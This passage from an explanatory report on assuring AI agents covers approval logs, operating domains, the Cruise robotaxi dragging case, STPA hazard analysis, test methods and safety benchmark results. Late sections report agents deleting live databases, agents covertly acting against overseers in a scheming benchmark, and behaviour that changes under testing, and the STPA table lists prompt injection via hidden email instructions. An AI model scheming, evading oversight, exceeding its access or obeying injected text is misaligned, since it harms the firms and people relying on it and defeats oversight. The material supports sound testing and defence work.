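A person who approves actions can make judgments that a fixed limit can't capture, such as whether an unusual invoice is genuine. Approval is most useful before irreversible actions. For reversible ones, a later review may be enough if it happens while they can still be undone.

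Approval fails when the approver has too little time. At 20 payments a minute, one person would have three seconds for each, which isn't enough to open an invoice and compare the account number. The firm could require approval only for new payees and unusually large amounts, and rely on the cap for the rest. An employee who gets six requests an hour has time to check each one properly.

Human approval also fails when the request omits the relevant fact. If the PocketOS agent had asked to delete "the staging volume", a careful person might have approved. Hsu and colleagues require a T2 system to show the specific resource that the action will affect. Software should take that information from the target system, because the model's own summary may repeat its mistake.

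The agent must also be unable to approve its own request, so the confirmation has to go through a channel the agent cannot reach. Crane suggests that the person type the volume's name or confirm through a separate route such as a text message. Typing the name would not stop an agent that controls the keyboard, and a code sent by email would not stop one that can read the person's email.

Even with enough time and information, people get used to approving. Hsu and colleagues cite long-standing research on automation, which found that people who supervise a competent system become slower and less attentive. They therefore judge a deployment's tier by its approval log as well as its settings. In a working T2 deployment, reviewers take time to decide and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the log shows that they approve reflexively, the deployment counts as T3 however the software is configured.

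The log can still be ambiguous. It might show 400 payment approvals with a median time of two seconds, no edits and no rejections. That speed is suspicious, but there could be no rejections either because nobody checked the proposals or because the agent made no mistakes. To tell which, Hsu and colleagues propose habituation tests, in which the firm occasionally inserts a wrong proposal and blocks it before it can take effect.

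If the firm inserts 20 payments with a wrong account number and the reviewer catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, one payment in 250 goes out with an error. A second approver will help less than one who worked independently would if both approvers see the same misleading screen, or if each relies on the other to check.

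Hsu and colleagues don't yet know what review speed is too fast, or whether a reviewer who catches planted errors will also catch an unusual case in real work. They also warn that managers could use the results to punish staff. A reviewer who expects punishment may start rejecting sound payments to look careful, which would make the log a poor measure of how well reviewers were checking.

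## Setting the limits of where the agent operates

An agent's operating domain specifies the conditions that its models, detectors, spending caps and human approval depend on. Human approval, for example, works only when requests are few enough to check. The deployment must be able to detect when it has left the domain and then reach a safe state.

### From roads to offices

The idea comes from SAE J3016, in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. A level alone gives little information about safety. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without needing anyone to take over, but only within its domain. So a shuttle on a fenced private road and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4.

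Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* extends the J3016 definition from vehicles to any AI system and describes a trade-off. Designers can automate almost everything if they restrict the surroundings tightly enough, as with driverless metro trains or robots in safety cages. In very open surroundings, Fraunhofer expects only lower levels of automation, such as human-supervised cars on public roads. Driverless taxis like Waymo's are an exception, though their operators still choose which streets to serve.

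Khlaaf argued in 2023 that every AI system should have an operating domain. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying "vehicles" for all purposes. She thinks a general-purpose model without a stated domain has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as a sensor or the training data), legally protected characteristics such as age, and the assets at stake.

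These headings are more useful to an assessor for finding hazards than for deciding whether an agent is inside its domain at a given moment. Disability, for example, identifies people the agent might harm, but it isn't an operating condition that the agent can enter or leave.

For financial agents, Hsu and colleagues tie the domain more closely to testing. They list 52 candidate uses in nine lines of business, from payments to insurance, and the chosen use determines the test environment. They also expect an agent to recognise requests outside its domain. For example, an agent assessed for market research should refuse to act on a margin call, a broker's demand that a client put up more money to cover possible losses. The list of uses is preliminary and leaves out anything an attacker might do.

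### What a usable statement contains

A statement that draws on all these proposals would cover the task, the users, the data, the physical or technical conditions, how fast those conditions change, other agents, adversaries and the cost of failure. Each entry should come with a way to tell that the agent has crossed the limit. For the accountancy firm's office assistant, it might look like this:

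| Part | Stated limit | What would reveal a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scheduling and routine questions, no advice to clients | The wording of the request |
| Users | The office manager | The login, unless someone else is at her desk |
| Data | The manager's own mail and calendar | The account that each file comes from |
| Conditions | Mail and calendar services both working | Error messages and test requests |
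| Speed of change | Calendar data less than five minutes old | The time stamp on each reading |
| Other agents | No other software edits the calendar | Nothing, if its edits look like the manager's |
| Adversaries | Strangers may write anything, but colleagues' accounts are secure | Nothing, if a thief writes from a colleague's account |
| Cost of failure | Meetings that can be rebooked, no tax deadlines | The title of the event, if it is accurate |

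Limits set on each condition separately can still allow dangerous combinations of conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a domain's taxonomy, which gives the range for each condition, from its ontology, which describes how the conditions affect one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

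The warehouse robot can also be unsafe even when each condition is within its allowed range. Suppose its domain allows speeds of up to 2 metres per second and both dry and wet floors, and it reliably detects a person 0.8 metres away. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the robot can slow by 4.9 metres per second every second on a dry floor, it stops from full speed in about 0.4 metres. If it can slow by only 2 metres per second every second on a wet floor, it needs 1 metre and hits the person. The domain must therefore also limit the speed on wet floors to below about 1.8 metres per second, and lower still to allow for reaction time.

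### Detecting that the agent has left

Two rows of the assistant's table have "Nothing" in the last column. These crossings are hidden from the assistant, so a better model or a stricter prompt won't help it detect them. For example, the assistant could follow the rule about secure accounts perfectly and still obey a thief who has a colleague's password.

The firm could add an input channel, such as an alert from the mail provider when someone logs in to a colleague's account from a new country. It could have something other than the agent enforce the boundary, such as by removing every other program's right to edit the calendar. Or it could redefine the boundary in terms of something the agent can observe. "No changes to client meetings based on an email alone" is a stricter limit than "no hijacked accounts", but software can check it.

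Some breaches of the agent's limits can be detected only from many readings. The warehouse robot's domain required people to be in no more than 5% of aisles. If that figure rises to 10%, no single reading will show it, but the detector will sound in 13.5% of aisles instead of 9.25%. Suppose the software takes the robot out of service if it counts more than 46 alarms over 400 aisles. It will do this by mistake in about 5% of such periods when occupancy hasn't changed, and correctly in about 86% when occupancy has doubled. But if occupancy has doubled, the robot will already have driven into about four occupied aisles by the end of the count.

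Delay also matters when the agent can sense the boundary directly. Suppose a car needs to see 50 metres ahead, fog can reduce visibility by 10 metres every second, and the car and driver together take 3.5 seconds to detect the fog and respond. The warning has to start at 50 + 10 × 3.5 = 85 metres. In general:

warning threshold = true limit + speed of change × time to detect and respond

A statement that omits the speed of change gives nobody the means to set this margin.

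Software that flags inputs unlike those in the training data does not determine whether the current situation lies in the operating domain, though developers sometimes rely on it, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. A request for tax advice is outside the assistant's domain even if the training data contained thousands of similar requests, while an invitation in Icelandic may be unusual but still within the domain.

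### What lapses on exit

Bensalem and colleagues explain what an operator loses when an agent leaves its domain. Their example is a care-home robot instructed to visit three rooms and check on the residents. One layer of software compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules. A second uses sensor data to check whether the robot's current surroundings are within its domain. This layer blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a poorly lit corridor only at reduced speed. A third controls the robot's movements and the force of its arm from moment to moment.

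Each layer's guarantee depends on an assumption and supplies the assumption for the next layer. The third layer's guarantee against collisions, for example, assumes that the robot is in its domain. Outside that domain, the guarantee doesn't apply. The robot may still steer well, but the earlier evidence no longer supports a claim that it will.

Suppose 98% of a robot's trips stay inside its domain, and tests have established that 99.9% of those trips cause no harm. The share of all trips that cause harm could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if no trip outside the domain causes harm, to about 2.1%, if every one does. More tests inside the domain would hardly narrow that range.

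For a system that stays within its assumptions, Bensalem and colleagues give a lower limit on the probability that all three guarantees hold together. If the guarantees hold with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*, the limit is *p* + *q* + *r* − 2, so guarantees of 99% each hold together with a probability of at least 97%. The formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently, which is useful because one language model may support several of them. But the three probabilities are hard to measure because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and the operator has to estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes.

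Ending every guarantee at the boundary can seem too strict, since a corridor slightly darker than the permitted minimum is probably almost as safe as one at the limit. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken in proportion to how far conditions stray outside the domain. This requires a measure of distance, which exists for light or speed, but nobody has a satisfactory one for the meaning of a plan. Changing "cancel Tuesday's meeting" to "cancel Tuesday's meetings" adds only one letter, yet it could cancel a whole day of meetings. So the strict rule is safer for office agents, and the firm should treat any work done outside the domain as unchecked.

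### Deriving a boundary from records

In some settings, experts cannot write down every combination of conditions in advance. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the boundary from records of past operation instead. Each recorded condition contributes to a score for the conditions around it. The contribution is 1 at the recorded point, 0.61 at a distance of one "width" and 0.14 at two. The method sets the widths from the typical gaps between records, and combines the contributions *a₁*, *a₂* and so on into one score:

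score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using records they had held back, so that it would exclude no more than about 10% of similar conditions in future.

In a test on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was already known, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were within that domain. But the method accepted only 59% of the conditions in that domain for the system's vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

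The method excludes forbidden conditions much better than a simple outline drawn around the data. In another test, the researchers removed a block of conditions from the vertical records and treated it as forbidden. The convex hull of the remaining records, which is the smallest outline without dents that encloses them, wrongly included 55% of the forbidden test points. The new method wrongly included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the researchers supplied examples of forbidden conditions.

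The score falls gradually, so an operator can also set graded warnings. A vehicle might slow down at one score and ask for help at a lower one, before it reaches the boundary.

Christensen and colleagues warn that the result shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If a company's cars had often driven through fog, the derived domain would include fog even if the cameras could barely see through it. The method also depends on new conditions resembling the old ones, and the researchers have not tested it with mislabelled records. It is most useful for checking an expert's statement, because it can reveal conditions that the expert permits but in which nobody has yet seen the system work.

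### Reaching a safe state

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. If the office assistant moves a meeting by deleting the old event and then creating a new one, a halt between the two steps leaves the client with no meeting. Hsu and colleagues therefore want evidence on whether an agent that works without approval can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data, undo changes and recover fully.

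For vehicles, J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that this means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though the remaining risk need not be minimal. A car might reach it by stopping in its lane or pulling over to the kerb. Pulling over is usually better because a stationary car in traffic can cause a collision or block an ambulance.

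### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), pulled over in San Francisco with a woman trapped underneath it. The taxi, which had no passengers, had been waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver, and both cars moved off when the light changed. The woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

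Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the woman, and 10 mph is about 16 km/h.

| Time | On the road | In the car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing | Soon predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and continues to accelerate |
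| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not check for a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Receives a camera image of the collision |
| −2.0 | | Loses track of her, then identifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | | Detects that something occupies the road, and commands steering and braking |
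| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | Has stopped because of wheel slip, without recognising a trapped person |

The car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. But the software took about half a second to command braking, and by then the car had covered roughly two-thirds of the distance to her.

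Published accounts differ on how well the car perceived her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. This fits the period before the Nissan hit her, but the car lost track of her less than a second later. According to Carrier Management (2024), the report also said the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees because the car had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan. He also argues that a person stranded in traffic is itself a warning.

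The reports are clearly biased towards Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The facts in them that count against Cruise are therefore more credible than the rest.

### Why pulling over caused further injury

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car's software either pulled over or stayed still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so it chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have had little benefit even if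 nobody had been hurt.

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no dependable way to check. The car's body hid much of the area beside and beneath it from the lidar. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The sensor data therefore contained the relevant information, which would not be the case with a true hidden state, and better software could have used it.

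Even with the software it had, the car had reason to stay still. It had braked because the object in front of it might be a person, and then it had hit the object. Suppose staying in the lane has a penalty of 1, for the obstruction and the small risk of another crash, and moving with a person underneath has a penalty of 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance of a person being under the car is below 0.1%. After such a collision, the car's readings did not justify an estimate that low.

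The reports don't attribute the injury to the street, the darkness or the weather, so specifying the usual driving conditions would not have prevented it. A fallback needs its own operating domain, and its own channels for checking that domain, because the agent uses the fallback when something has already gone wrong and its information about its surroundings may be poor. If the agent cannot check the conditions for one fallback, it needs another that depends on fewer conditions, which in this case was to stay still and wait.

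Cruise had remote assistance staff who could have helped. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier breakdowns, when Cruise cars blocked streets, may have influenced the design.

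Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered only what the car did after a collision. NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. In this case, the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way before the car reached her.

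### What became of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably disrupted playback in three of the meetings, and the representatives did not describe the dragging aloud.

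Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding the taxi service and merge Cruise's engineers into its work on driver assistance for private cars. GM cited the time and money the business would need, so the collision was not the only cause. Koopman thinks Cruise had to halt operations mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, rather than because of the collision itself.

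### Tests that reach live systems

A test environment is also an operating domain, and its most important condition is usually that nothing the agent does can affect anyone outside it. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent in an isolated test with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. Labeling an environment "test" does not isolate it, as the database deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr showed.

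The agent cannot easily notice such a mistake. Tests often imitate real systems as closely as possible, so a real system that the agent reaches by accident may look like part of the test. If its instructions also wrongly say that everything it can reach is simulated, the agent may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. A more capable agent may be more dangerous because it is more likely to find a route that the testers overlooked.

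The people who run the test must enforce the boundary from outside the agent. Before the agent starts, they can check that a server they own on the internet can't be reached from inside the test environment. They can also use credentials that no live system accepts, and have separate software stop the test if any traffic leaves the environment. They should repeat these checks after every change to the network, because a single new connection can let the agent attack someone else's system.

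### Agents without a fixed domain

This approach seems to fail for general-purpose agents. An owner may use one to plan a holiday in the morning and move money in the afternoon, and people buy such agents because nobody has to list those tasks in advance. If each use needed a separate assessment, as Khlaaf proposes, the assessments would always lag behind new uses. Hsu and colleagues concede that a platform where staff build their own agents has a domain that is "open by construction", and that one profile for everything on it would be too broad to mean much.

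The platform profile sets limits that apply to every session, whatever the task. The platform caps an agent's autonomy tier, and exceeding the cap requires a defined approval. Its software makes certain classes of action unavailable, so the limit doesn't depend on agents following a policy. No session can reach data outside its authorised context. An assessor can test these limits directly by opening sessions and trying to exceed them, without having to predict what people will use the platform for.

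Each agent's profile refers to the platform's profile, and if the platform's profile becomes void, so does the agent's. One confirmed breach could therefore leave a bank with thousands of agents that have no valid profile. The bank needs to decide beforehand which agents it would switch off.

Spending limits on separate sessions add up, so the platform also needs a cap across all of them. The limit for each session is also hard to set, because a single ceiling high enough for a team that needs to make payments of 50,000 euros would let an agent that books meeting rooms spend just as much. The platform could instead start every session with a low ceiling and raise it only for a stated task and a limited time, so that each risky use again has a small operating domain.

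Hsu and colleagues state that a platform's profile covers only containment. The ceiling can prevent a general-purpose agent from sending a client's file to a stranger, but it can't show whether the agent's tax advice is correct. An employee who acts on bad advice may cause harm even if the agent stays within its limits. For uses where a wrong answer is itself dangerous, someone still has to specify a domain and test the agent within it. The platform can help by blocking those uses until the testing is done.

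## Deriving the assurance questions and collecting evidence

Blocking a use until someone has tested it helps only if the tests cover the ways that use could go wrong. An assessor can identify these from the deployment record with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson. Engineers usually apply it to machines such as aircraft and infusion pumps. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers have recently started to use it on frontier AI systems.

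### From losses to unsafe actions

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. In the first, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings, and it should be something the designer can influence. At a nuclear plant, for example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind direction is part of the surroundings.

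Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, through which commands, and with what feedback. The deployment record already contains most of this information, because action interfaces carry the commands and perception channels carry the feedback. Third, the analyst identifies the situations in which each command would be unsafe, and fourth, why the controller might give it anyway.

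For the accountancy firm's assistant, the losses might be a leak of a client's confidential information and a missed deadline. Three hazards could lead to these losses: someone can read client information they have no right to see, a colleague relies on a false or outdated message, and a colleague never receives information the assistant was supposed to pass on.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

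1. The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed. The brakes stay off after landing.
2. The controller gives the command when it shouldn't, or with the wrong details. The brakes come on during take-off, or more strongly on one side.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on several seconds after touchdown.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

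Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. An analysis that uses them can still be incomplete, because the analyst can overlook a situation in which one of them is dangerous.

The description of each unsafe action should state the actual situation rather than the controller's belief about it. "The assistant sends client details to a channel that an outside guest can read" is a good description. If the analyst instead wrote "when it wrongly believes the channel is private", the description would assume one cause, and the analyst might miss others, such as a guest who joins after the assistant has checked.

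The analyst also ignores existing safeguards at this stage. The office manager approves every chat message, but she may approve a bad one, so the list should include unsafe messages she is expected to catch. Her approval is also a command, and the analyst can examine it in the same four ways. For example, she might approve an urgent message too late.

### Questions about "send message"

To find the causes, the analyst looks for faults in the information that reaches the controller. These include wrong or missing inputs, missing or delayed feedback, inaccurate measurements and conflicting commands from another controller (Thomas, 2025, *Developing STPA Scenarios*). A correct command can also fail because nothing carries it out.

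This step is harder for AI agents. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, explains that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for trained neural networks. An engineer can read the rule that an ordinary brake controller uses to turn a sensor reading into a command. A language model has no such readable rule, so the analyst has to change its inputs and observe what it does.

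The fourth way applies only to actions that last for some time. Sending a single message is almost instant, but the assistant may send a series of reminders, which it can end too soon or continue for too long. The table applies the method to the assistant's chat tool.

| Unsafe action | Missing or false input that could cause it | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent: a colleague never hears that a client has cancelled | The mail feed has stopped, but its last messages look current | How soon does the assistant notice a stopped feed? | Freeze each feed in a test account and time the response |
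| Sent wrongly: client details go to a channel with an outside guest | No list of the channel's members | Does anything check who will receive a message? | Add a guest to a test channel and confirm that the chat tool refuses to send |
| Sent wrongly: a stranger's email prompts a message | Instructions hidden in the email | How often does planted text change a message? | Repeated attacks, with separate results for each scenario |
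| Wrong details: the message gives the wrong meeting time | A time without its time zone | Are times correct for clients abroad? | Drafts based on old invitations, compared with the known times |
| Too early: the assistant announces a time the client hasn't accepted | A calendar entry that looks the same before and after acceptance | Can the assistant tell the difference? | Pairs of test events that differ only in acceptance |
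| Too late: a warning arrives after the meeting starts | No sign that the draft is still awaiting approval | What happens to a draft that nobody approves? | Approval times in the log, and a test in which the manager doesn't respond |
| Stopped too soon: reminders end before a document arrives | An automatic reply that looks like an answer | Does the assistant check for the document itself? | Tests with automatic replies and wrong attachments |
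| Continued too long: reminders go on after the document arrives | The client delivered it on paper | What ends a series of reminders? | A limit in the chat tool, tested with reminders that nobody answers |
| Not carried out: a correct message never arrives | The chat service reports success too soon | Does the assistant confirm delivery? | Block delivery in a test account and read the assistant's report |

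The firm can answer some of these questions without running the model. To check the rule about guests, someone can try sending a message to the test channel directly through the chat tool. Other questions depend on the model's judgement, so the firm must run the model many times to answer them. The paper document is hidden from the assistant, and testing won't change that, so the firm needs a limit on reminders or a way for staff to record deliveries.

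Nine questions is a lot for one tool, and the assessor should repeat the exercise for every action the credentials allow. Each unsafe action leads to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so the assessor can start with the actions that could cause the worst losses. For a browser, the assessor can again work backwards from each hazard to the routes that lead to it.

A firm might ask a language model to draft such a table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that do this, and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. Someone who knows the firm's work should therefore check the draft, particularly for missing rows.

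### Four kinds of test

Replaying recorded data is the cheapest test. The assessor gives the assistant last year's invitations and compares its drafts with the correct times. Replay is repeatable, so the firm can run the same month of mail through two models. But if the assistant asks a client a question that the manager never asked, the archive contains no answer. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of departing from the record at each step, only 36% of its 20-step tasks will stay on the recorded path to the end, so replay is better for single decisions than for long tasks.

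A simulation responds to the agent's actions and can include dangerous events that are rare in practice, such as a stopped feed or a hijacked account. But it contains only what its developers thought to include. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generated 1,800 test scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios based on a structured description of each industry's rules covered only 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around invented users. The first method's advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios could have been due to chance.

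In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs and records what it would do, while people do the work. It therefore encounters unusual names, misspellings and interruptions that a simulation may lack. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. It was a simulation that exposed the faulty rule. Their account is brief and self-reported, but it illustrates that shadow mode is useful only if someone knows the right answers.

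Shadow mode can't show what happens after the agent acts, because nobody replies to an unsent message. The manager may also read drafts more carefully during a trial than she would six months later. The firm must also enforce the restriction through the agent's credentials and apply it to web searches as well as messages.

Limited live use tests the agent with the real software and the people who react to it. Any harm is real too, so the firm should start with a few users, reversible actions and caps that keep exposure low. Small trials reveal common problems but usually miss rare ones. If the assistant sends ten messages a day for two working weeks and one message in 1,000 leaks client data, the trial has less than a 10% chance of including a leak.

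### How BeSafe-Bench tests agents

The earlier figures from BeSafe-Bench came from simulations. Li and colleagues started with ordinary tasks in four settings: working copies of websites, an Android phone, household scenes in which a model plans a robot's steps, and a robot arm. For each website and phone task, GPT-5 chose a suitable risk from a set of categories, rewrote the task so that the risk could arise, and specified what would count as triggering it. For the robot tasks, a language model added physical dangers.

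Every test began with a fresh copy of the environment, so damage from one couldn't affect the next. Fixed rules checked the results where possible, and GPT-5 judged the rest. Only visible effects counted, so an agent that tried to do something dangerous and failed was scored as safe.

| Agent | Setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
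| GPT-5 | Websites | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | Phone | 17.3% | 6.7% | 50.7% | 25.3% |
| AutoGLM | Phone | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | Household planning | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Robot arm | 35.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

A single safety score would hide much of this. As in RiOSWorld, an agent can appear safe because it lacks the skill to complete a task. GPT-5 was safe in 68% of the phone tasks, but it failed to complete three-quarters of those, often before it could reach the danger. In the household scenes, it completed about two-thirds of the tasks, most of them unsafely.

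The household tests also show why an assessor should check the steps as well as the result. One version of Qwen3-VL met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9% of those that applied along the way, so an assessor who checked only the end result would have missed most of the violations.

GPT-5 helped write the tasks, judged some of the results and was also one of the agents tested, which could have biased its scores. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may do much better. The scoring method is still useful because it separates an agent that works safely from one that can't do the job.

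### Whether benchmarks agree

A firm might want to choose a safe model from published scores and skip some of its own tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm consists of harmful requests from users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules when under pressure to meet targets. The table shows the rate of unsafe results for four of the models.

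| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The researchers found no evidence that the four benchmarks rank models consistently. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, was 0.10, compared with an average of about 0.25 for four random rankings. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since a model that refuses to help a criminal may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent give opposite impressions of three leading models, even though both are meant to test prompt injection. InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because 10 of the 12 scored zero.

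The AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on this result. Opus 4.6's rate of 100% is far above the 17.8% that Anthropic reported for single injections in its own test. Li, Fung and colleagues think the most capable models scored badly because they follow every instruction, including injected ones. However, accidentally reversing the scale would produce similar scores. Correcting for such a reversal would make Grok 4.20 the least safe of the 11 models with complete results on all four benchmarks and raise W above 0.5. Nobody has reported such an error, but the possibility makes the finding of no agreement less certain.

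Even if the rankings turn out to agree better, published scores can't replace the firm's own tests. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified sandboxes and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every task would score well on them. The firm can use its own questions to choose among benchmarks. For example, AgentDojo is relevant to the row about a stranger's email but not to the one about time zones.

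### What 300 runs without a failure can show

Suppose the assistant drafts 300 messages in independent tests and none is unsafe. The true failure rate may still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, the assessor looks for the failure rate *p* at which a clean record of *n* runs would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 runs, *p* is about 1%, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.049. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of *p*. The last column of the table applies each bound to an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, such as one that processes payments for a bank.

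| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day consistent with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate. The agent may never fail, but 300 clean runs can't rule out 100 failures a day. At the accountancy firm, where the assistant might send 20 messages a day, the same bound allows about one failure a week. The firm could tolerate one wrong meeting time a week, but leaking a tax return every week would ruin it.

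If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the assessor needs 473 runs in total, with no other failures, to bring it back to 1%. After the developers fix the fault, the firm should test the new version again, preferably on cases they haven't seen. Rerunning only the failed case isn't enough to report 300 successes, because a change to the model or its prompt can affect the other 299 cases.

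The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester repeats 30 scenarios ten times each and the assistant always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5% of scenarios. Repetition helps find behavior that varies between runs, but it doesn't replace testing a variety of scenarios.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Testing 300 messages about local meetings provides no bound for clients abroad, and the claim no longer applies when the assistant leaves its operating domain. The firm would need 2,700 clean runs to get a separate 1% bound for each of the nine unsafe actions.

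Testing can't practically establish very low failure rates. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs requires about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take almost six years if each took a minute and they ran one after another. For the most serious harms, the firm should rely on limits outside the model, because the rules for those limits may be simple enough for an engineer to check every case.

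### Agents that behave differently when tested

A more fundamental objection is that an agent may behave well in tests and badly in use, even if it isn't deceptive. Test details such as invented names, round numbers and a mailbox with only six messages may be enough to change what a model does. If an agent is safe in every test but fails in 5% of live tasks, increasing the number of tests from 300 to 30,000 will only produce a lower, more misleading upper bound on its failure rate.

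Some evidence from 2026 suggests that small changes in a test can have large effects. Li, Fung and colleagues used a benchmark called Scheming Propensity, which measures whether agents covertly act against the people who oversee them. Removing a single tool reduced the rate of this behavior from 59% to 3%, and increased oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%. An assessor who leaves out one tool, or watches more closely than usual, may therefore measure behavior quite different from the deployed agent's, though these results don't show that the agents recognized a test.

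Hsu and colleagues, who proposed the Agent Reliability Profile for banks, list the problem as an open research question. The firm can partly address it by making tests resemble real work, with the same tools, permissions and volume of messages. It can also compare the assistant's behavior before and after deployment. Suppose the assistant asked for help in 30 of 300 test tasks but in only 12 of its first 300 live tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The live tasks may have been easier, but the firm should investigate before it gives the assistant more freedom.

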